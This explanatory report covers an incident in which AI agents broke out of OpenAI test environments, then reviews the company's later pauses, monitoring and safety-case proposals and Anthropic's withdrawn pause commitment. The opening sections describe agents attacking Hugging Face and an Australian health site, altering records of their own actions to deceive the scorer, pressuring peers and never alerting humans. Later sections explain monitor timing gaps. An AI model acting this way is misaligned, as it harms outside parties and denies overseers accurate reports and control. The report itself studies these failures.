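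Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their runs but might teach the others something. Agents acting as recruiters sometimes pressured them to volunteer. A wish to score well therefore does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together.

The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One noted that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for data access because it considered this manipulative, although the group was already using stolen access. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

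Agents also altered records of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts METR studied. All the changes METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer. The agents rarely wrote about hiding from people.

### What METR could examine

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning. METR estimates that these covered just over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

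Nobody could read so much material in the time available, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it was lying but could not rule this out. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives.

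OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the start of the behaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators could not run the research model. They also did not examine the questions that matter most for deciding whether the next experiment is safe: how the model had learned to behave this way, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

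OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. METR took no payment, but it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its editing decisions. One reader, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States.

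### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had also used a few other outsiders' accounts during separate tests. It also found that in May, agents in an unrelated experiment had used Hugging Face accounts that did not belong to them. METR notes that other companies' agents have set up unauthorised message boards too.

The Australian case caused the most political trouble. An OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying the files held combined medical statistics, not individuals' records, and the impact was "relatively minor". The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*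 (2026) mentions three other government systems that the agent may have compromised.

Australia complained mainly about how long OpenAI took to report the breach. Most reports date the breach to June, although AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026). By then, OpenAI had published its technical report on Hugging Face. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026). His government set up a taskforce to determine whether the agent's actions had broken the law and whether existing laws were adequate.

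OpenAI told Hugging Face about its involvement on the day it made the connection, so the main failure there was in detection. The Australian government could not look for damage or close the gap until it knew about the incident. The delay mattered little because the files were fairly harmless, but it would have mattered more if an agent had reached patient records or a power grid.

### California's lawsuit

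A coalition of 15 American states also demanded explanations from OpenAI. The company was only testing the experimental model, which is why the case matters to the debate about experiments. The coalition's account, in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly describes the model as "released".

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and calls it a public nuisance, a legal term for a danger or interference that affects the public at large (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). It argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents and rejected any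 attempt to "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer.

OpenAI's own reports contain some evidence that helps California. Staff had seen agents misbehave in May, and on 27 June they let a run continue after an alert. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In OpenAI's favour, the company had checked its sandbox beforehand, and the agents got out through software flaws that nobody knew about. If California wins, AI companies may become more careful about models they don't intend to sell.

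### An ordinary security failure or a warning

There is a good case for treating the break-in as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, turned off their safeguards, left its best monitoring switched off and missed several warnings. Human hackers regularly do worse damage. The agents were trying to get a good test score and misunderstood how to do it. In a later test, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. On this view, the remedy is better security, and the incident is weak evidence about superintelligence.

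OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators agrees, and suggests in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one people get. The agents got past controls that OpenAI had considered strong, worked together in ways it had not intended, and attacked another company without instructions from any person. They ran on a model that no customer had used, so checks at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

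The two readings are compatible. Accidents with dangerous technology often involve ordinary mistakes, and a company that makes such mistakes with today's agents could make them with a system past the threshold. The safety case for a future experiment would have to allow for impossible tasks, staff who misjudge an alert and monitoring that someone forgot to extend. The incident is strong evidence that experiments can harm outsiders before a system is released, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want. These agents showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, though they did show that a trivial goal can lead to a serious attack.

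The break-in clearly belongs to the period that Yudkowsky and Soares call "Before" in the first-attempt argument. People stopped the agents, repaired the damage and learned a lot about how impossible tasks and contact between agents can lead to trouble. OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its safeguards. In this case, Christiano's view that researchers can learn from trial and error seems right.

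But OpenAI needed several errors to learn the lesson. Agents reached the internet in May and took over an internal service in June, and after the repairs in July they escaped again within about a day. Even on 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. Each failure was a warning, but for two months the people in charge did not recognise what they were seeing. They could miss the early warnings and still recover because none of those failures was irreversible.

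The agents were also fairly easy to study. They left tens of thousands of messages, wrote out their intentions, and made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI's confidence in its monitoring depends partly on such openness. A more capable system could be just as willing to ignore its limits and much better at hiding it.

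## OpenAI's training pauses and its conditions for resuming

OpenAI stopped part of its training in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and did so again two months later when another agent got out of its test environment. Both times, the company set its own conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. AI companies have rarely held back their own experiments for safety reasons, so the two pauses are useful evidence of how much a developer will give up voluntarily.

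### The first pause

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers in any experiment where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This was drastic, because a model cannot practise much programming without running code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code. They then reviewed the experiments one by one, letting some resume and holding others back for changes.

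OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates this pause to late July. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environment, extended monitoring to more experiments, and attacked their own defences to look for weaknesses (red-teaming). OpenAI described the pause publicly on 18 August, after it had ended.

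OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. The company first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller-scale training, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The pause was therefore only partial. OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining, and after the two weeks it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The two-week pause applied to models intended for release, but most of the July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The restrictions on running code were broader and covered research models too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

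### The Critical threshold and Astra

New tests gave OpenAI a second reason for caution in early August. They showed a large advance in the hacking skills of Astra, a model in development that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold.

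The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that the company first published in December 2023. The framework sets capability thresholds for several kinds of danger and specifies what OpenAI must do when a model reaches them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them.
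- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

GPT-5.6 Sol had reached High, a threshold below Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it must also reduce the risks during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

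The stricter rule makes sense because a model this good at hacking can do damage before it is released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes the danger that a criminal could use the model for an attack from the danger that the model could attack something without authorisation. Criminals mostly have to wait for a release or steal the model, but a model can act without authorisation as soon as it has tools, which is often during training.

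However, the rule takes effect late, because OpenAI can test only what training has already produced. The company reduced this problem by acting on suspicion while the tests were still under way. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

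Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get this rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen answers to that test in its training data, OpenAI built another from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

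### The August safeguards

OpenAI relies on three kinds of safeguard. Alignment training should make a model less likely to do something harmful, security measures limit what it can reach if it tries, and monitoring should catch the attempt so that people can respond.

Several of the security changes address what went wrong in July. The agents had exploited an internal service that many experiments shared, so OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also put stronger barriers around programs that models write, and arranged its networks so that breaking a single barrier would not give access to the internet. The strictest rules apply to all work involving Astra and to all research on hacking. On 18 August, a significant number of experiments had still not moved to the new environment, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first.

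The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

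This rule requires a stop when there is doubt. On 27 June, by contrast, staff looked into an alert and advised that there was no need to interrupt the run. The two 30-minute periods would also have been short enough in July, when the agents took many hours to gain high-level control of Hugging Face's computers. A more capable system might need much less than an hour.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, though the amount varies a good deal between experiments. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The extra computing is a substantial burden for a company short of chips, and it gives an advantage to a competitor that skips monitoring.

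The system's reliability also depends on the signs it can detect, and Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The detectors that inspect internal activity may partly compensate, but the later stages still depend on what the model writes and does.

### Evidence that Astra would behave

OpenAI said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it did not announce a threshold. When it restarted the large run, it said it was doing so because the new safety and security requirements were in place. Outsiders could not tell from these statements how much evidence OpenAI had required or how close the decision had been.

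The company did publish some test results. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that the July agents had been working on, and put them in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused to approve one of its actions.

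These are good results on the behaviour that caused the trouble in July. But OpenAI's alignment training for Astra had concentrated on respecting security restrictions, and the test closely resembled an incident the company had just studied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored almost perfectly on familiar tests, but it then misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI itself called alignment training only one layer of safety.

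Misuse was a separate problem. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Requests it didn't refuse would still have to get past other filters. OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

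OpenAI concluded that these safeguards were sufficient and said it would release Astra "soon". Earlier coverage listed alongside Newton's *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026) suggests that the model was out, as GPT-6 Astra, by about 3 September. That was about a month after the two-week pause ended and roughly two weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed the pause.

### The second pause

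On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during a test reached the internet and acted there without authorisation. It was the first such incident OpenAI had reported since introducing its new safeguards, and it came 23 days after the company restarted the large run. As Kahn concludes, the August improvements were not enough.

OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September and announced that it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models. This pause seems to have been broader than before. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped". Inference means running a model to produce output, and a company can't test a model or train it by RL without it. Carroll was presumably referring to inference for research, since he was writing about the security of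 the training environment.

OpenAI set two conditions for resuming but did not set a date. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions, and it had to do more red-teaming of the whole system. The second condition is demanding because the August red-teaming had missed the September gap, but fixing only the known gap would have repeated the mistake of early July.

Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the September agent ran for two and a half hours. Under the August rules, the two half-hour periods should add up to at most an hour. But that hour starts only when the monitoring system detects a concern, so an agent that the system is slow to detect can run for much longer without anyone breaking the rules.

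On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes new offline environments for training and testing, and the resumption of frontier training behind stronger defences. OpenAI also decided to start a new run instead of continuing the old one. Starting again wastes the computing power already used, but it avoids carrying over any habit the old model may have learned of looking for ways round its limits. Better containment would not remove such a habit, because it would be stored in the model's weights.

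### Safety cases in other industries

Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should have to show before continuing a training run. The guidelines use the idea of a safety case, which comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that can withstand challenge and applies to one particular use of a system.

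Suppose the operator of a nuclear plant claims that the reactor will stay cool if a pump fails. The safety case would break this into smaller claims, for example that a second pump starts in time and that the same fault cannot disable both pumps. Each would need evidence, such as test records or calculations. A regulator can then challenge any step, which is much harder with a general assurance that the plant is safe.

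The work begins well before such an argument is complete. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system, which usually includes the parts the designer controls. If the boundary is too small, nobody takes responsibility for some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. Engineers also state the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, because they cannot show that it is safe in every imaginable situation. They then estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, and look for ways to reduce the risk. They continue this work from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

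Researchers had been recommending safety cases for AI for some time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that governments should encourage companies to write and share them, and should consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. OpenAI's guidelines apply the idea earlier than a traditional safety case for deployment, because they cover the training run itself.

### OpenAI's September guidelines

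OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". The guidelines' three parts cover technical safeguards, how a company organises its decisions, and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned.

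The organisational rules are the most concrete. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior leaders should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

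Individual vetoes are an improvement on a majority vote because a head of safety who is outnumbered can still stop a run. But all the leaders named work for the company, and a veto does little good if using it damages their careers. Including safety in performance reviews is meant to address this. How well it works will depend on how the company treats someone who delays an expensive run over a danger that turns out not to exist.

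Another rule would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This protects against staff missing an alert that arrives at night or among many others. It would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded to the alert but misjudged what they saw.

Under the guidelines, companies should also track where they have used a model's output. Developers often use one model to write training data for another or to score its answers. If the first model turns out to be misaligned, they need to know which other models it has influenced so that they can undo the effects.

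OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of ability. An engineer who replaces a pump with a slightly larger one can reuse most of the safety evidence for the old pump. Evidence about an AI model may not apply to a slightly larger one, because the larger model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, including escaping an environment that contained its predecessor.

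The deeper difficulty, according to Long, is that applying the standard methods to a highly capable AI raises unsolved scientific questions. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI could have drawn a sensible boundary around its test environment and described the conditions inside it. But its agents, unlike the pumps in an industrial plant, looked for a way out, and they ended up working in conditions that nobody had considered.

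### Whether safety cases would stop a dangerous run

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks relying on safety cases would be a mistake at present. In the version he discusses, a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and must halt development if they are not convinced.

One of his objections is that this might come too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Blocking deployments also does nothing about other dangers, such as the theft of research ideas that would help someone else build a dangerous model. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection about timing, because they take effect earlier, during training. But they still let a company keep making a model more capable until someone finds the argument for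 the next step unconvincing.

Westover's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and companies might do what they would have done anyway "but now with a stamp of approval".

This could happen, and Ord and colleagues' formula shows that the chance of a safety argument being flawed can far outweigh the risk that the argument estimates. However, the objection is strongest when safety cases are used to approve runs. A company that has to write down its reasons may discover that it has none for some important claim, and a weak safety case is still useful if it leads to a pause. Nobody can yet write a convincing case for a very capable model, so a strict reviewer would refuse permission,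 but Westover worries that real reviewers will not be strict.

### The safeguards in November

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards at each stage of a model's life. During research, the main protection is containment. Once staff start using a model inside the company, it needs access to real systems to do useful work, so the emphasis shifts to testing its alignment and monitoring its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI also has to prevent misuse among a very large number of customers. The document includes procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing them.

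日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that during the research stage, OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours measure different things, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In June and September, much of the danger came before the order, while people had yet to notice the problem or decide that it was serious. The automatic stop is probably the more important change because it removes the human decision in the clearest cases. It still depends on the monitoring system detecting the connection.

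### Outside assessors inside the company

Outsiders may wonder whether OpenAI does what it has announced. Two days before publishing its November account, the company said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would send people to work inside it: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) shares METR's objection to testing only finished models and argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on company behavior that testers cannot check if they see only the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

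Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. They will look for this behaviour in testing and internal use, examine whether training encourages it, and check whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will do a smaller, six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests and how well they capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

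Transluce had already shown why outside scrutiny is useful. Kahn reports that in September it said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange around the time of the incident that led to the second pause.

The assessors will have far more time than METR's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI in the summer. The agreements also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, which should help readers tell whether a finding of no problems came from a full search or a restricted one.

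OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI companies closely, praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He also says the company appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, without mentioning that pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will turn out to be a step towards full access.

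The assessors' role is to investigate and report. The September guidelines give vetoes to OpenAI's own leaders, so an assessor who thought a run was too dangerous would have to persuade those leaders or, where the agreement allows, the public.

### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI writes the Preparedness Framework, tests its own models against it and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

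In theory, this committee has considerable power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, says the committee effectively has a right of approval, including the power to halt model releases. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI kept this responsibility when the company restructured. The group calls the July incident the most significant test of the arrangement so far. The test did not go well, since the trouble had begun two months before OpenAI disclosed it.

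OpenAI can also change the framework. In August it announced that it would revise the rules to cover training as well as deployment more fully. This is a reasonable response to an accident and seems likely to make the rules stricter, but OpenAI could also loosen them. An earlier update included a provision for adjusting its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a rival's recklessness could lead OpenAI to take more risk itself.

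The release of Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such decisions. On the day of the August announcement, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned that commercial pressure might end the pause, and that "the norm is fragile and the referee is absent". Within four weeks, OpenAI had confirmed that the model was Critical, declared its safeguards sufficient and released it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers then used Astra so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

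None of this proves that the release was premature. OpenAI had spent those weeks on tests and safeguards, and it kept the most dangerous abilities from most customers. The September incident is stronger evidence against the company's judgement, because it concerned the research environment's security, which OpenAI had declared good enough to restart its largest run. In its favour, OpenAI disclosed the failure within a week and stopped again, while it was short of computing power and its rivals were still training.

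OpenAI has responded to the charge of self-regulation by saying it wants binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in a post quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

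Binding rules enforced by someone other than OpenAI would answer much of the criticism, but public bodies are still some way from enforcing any. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute agrees that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. However, it offers companies its expertise and does not seek to impose requirements. In September, Altman discussed with his staff a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its competitors. Siddiqui notes that the competitors may be hard to persuade.

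## Anthropic's pause commitment and the difficulty of stopping alone

Altman's idea of a pause that competitors would join addresses a problem Anthropic had already faced. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that a company that stops while its competitors continue may leave the world less safe. If that is right, the public can't rely on a single careful developer to hold back a dangerous experiment.

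### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because they concerned models still several generations away.

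PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The commitment covered training as well as release and did not depend on what other companies did.

In a post about the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had also hoped competitors would copy the policy and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments to act. The first hope partly came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

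Anthropic had already adjusted some of the terms by then. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research. But early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare those safeguards faster. Anthropic said it had originally set this threshold too low. It may have been right, but the change showed how easily a company can revise a threshold as its models approach it.

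### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to work on safety while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

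Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards anyway in such cases, but evidence that had not convinced its own staff was unlikely to persuade governments and competitors.

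Another difficulty was that the higher safety levels would probably have required protection against the world's most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have set easy requirements for the levels it had not yet defined, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

These are real problems, and admitting them in advance is more honest than breaking a promise when the time comes to keep it. Yet Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the rest race ahead, had not arisen. It gave up the commitment because it expected keeping it to become costly. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken commitment, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The collective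 action argument is also hard to limit, because it could justify training almost any model as long as a less careful competitor was close behind.

### What would still make Anthropic stop

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but these depend on its competitors. The promise covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The table compares the two versions of the policy when Anthropic's safeguards are not good enough for such a model.

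| Situation | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have good safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
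| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Pause | No commitment to delay |

The situation in the last row is the most dangerous and seems the most likely. Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models. Even if it did, its lead might not last long. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects that Anthropic would have less than a month of lead to use for a pause.

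Anthropic replaced the general promise with new duties to inform the public. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, though the goals are not firm commitments. If it relies on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead with a risky model, it must discuss this in the report, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

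This openness has already been useful. METR's finding that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research came from a review of one of these reports. But the new terms don't oblige Anthropic to stop after a warning of that kind.

### The proposal of June 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic published the figures on its use of AI in research and proposed a way for developers to slow down together. In the post, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". This would require several leading developers to take part, each with a way to verify that the others were complying. Quartz (2026) reports that Clark, in a television interview, compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

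Anthropic asked for a way to pause AI development without saying when it would use it. This order makes sense, because developers could not build a verification system in the middle of an emergency. The request also required no sacrifice from Anthropic until others agreed. The Internet Governance Project doubted that anyone needed a way to pause. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the project's own research, which disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system.

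The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a different objection a few days later, in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that if a company wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the developer with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would then stand still "by definition", and no company would pull far ahead. Anthropic was doing the opposite. It used its best model for its own research and, Howard claimed, had said it would sabotage others who tried to do the same.

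Howard's rule would not completely stop progress at the frontier. The leader could still advance using its older models and human researchers, and a competitor using the leader's model could overtake it. The rule would then apply to the new leader, and the process could repeat. The proposal is better at preventing a concentration of power than at slowing AI down, and Howard says he doesn't want to slow self-improvement. But he identified a step Anthropic could have taken alone, which was to stop using its best model to build the next one. Using it that way added to the pace that Anthropic said might need to be slowed.

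### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed with a simple mathematical model how competition can push even a careful developer into danger. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety effort s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
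- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. Both know these numbers, and enmity is 0.5.

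1. A would like to be completely safe. With s = 1, its score is −0.2, so B can win with any safety level below 0.7.
2. If B lets A win, B gets 0.5, the value of a rival's certain success. If B wins with a safety level just below 0.7, it can expect almost 0.7. B therefore cuts its precautions and overtakes A.
3. A has to lower its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. This happens at 0.6. B would then have to go below 0.3 to win, so winning is worth slightly less than 0.3. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3.
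4. A wins with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

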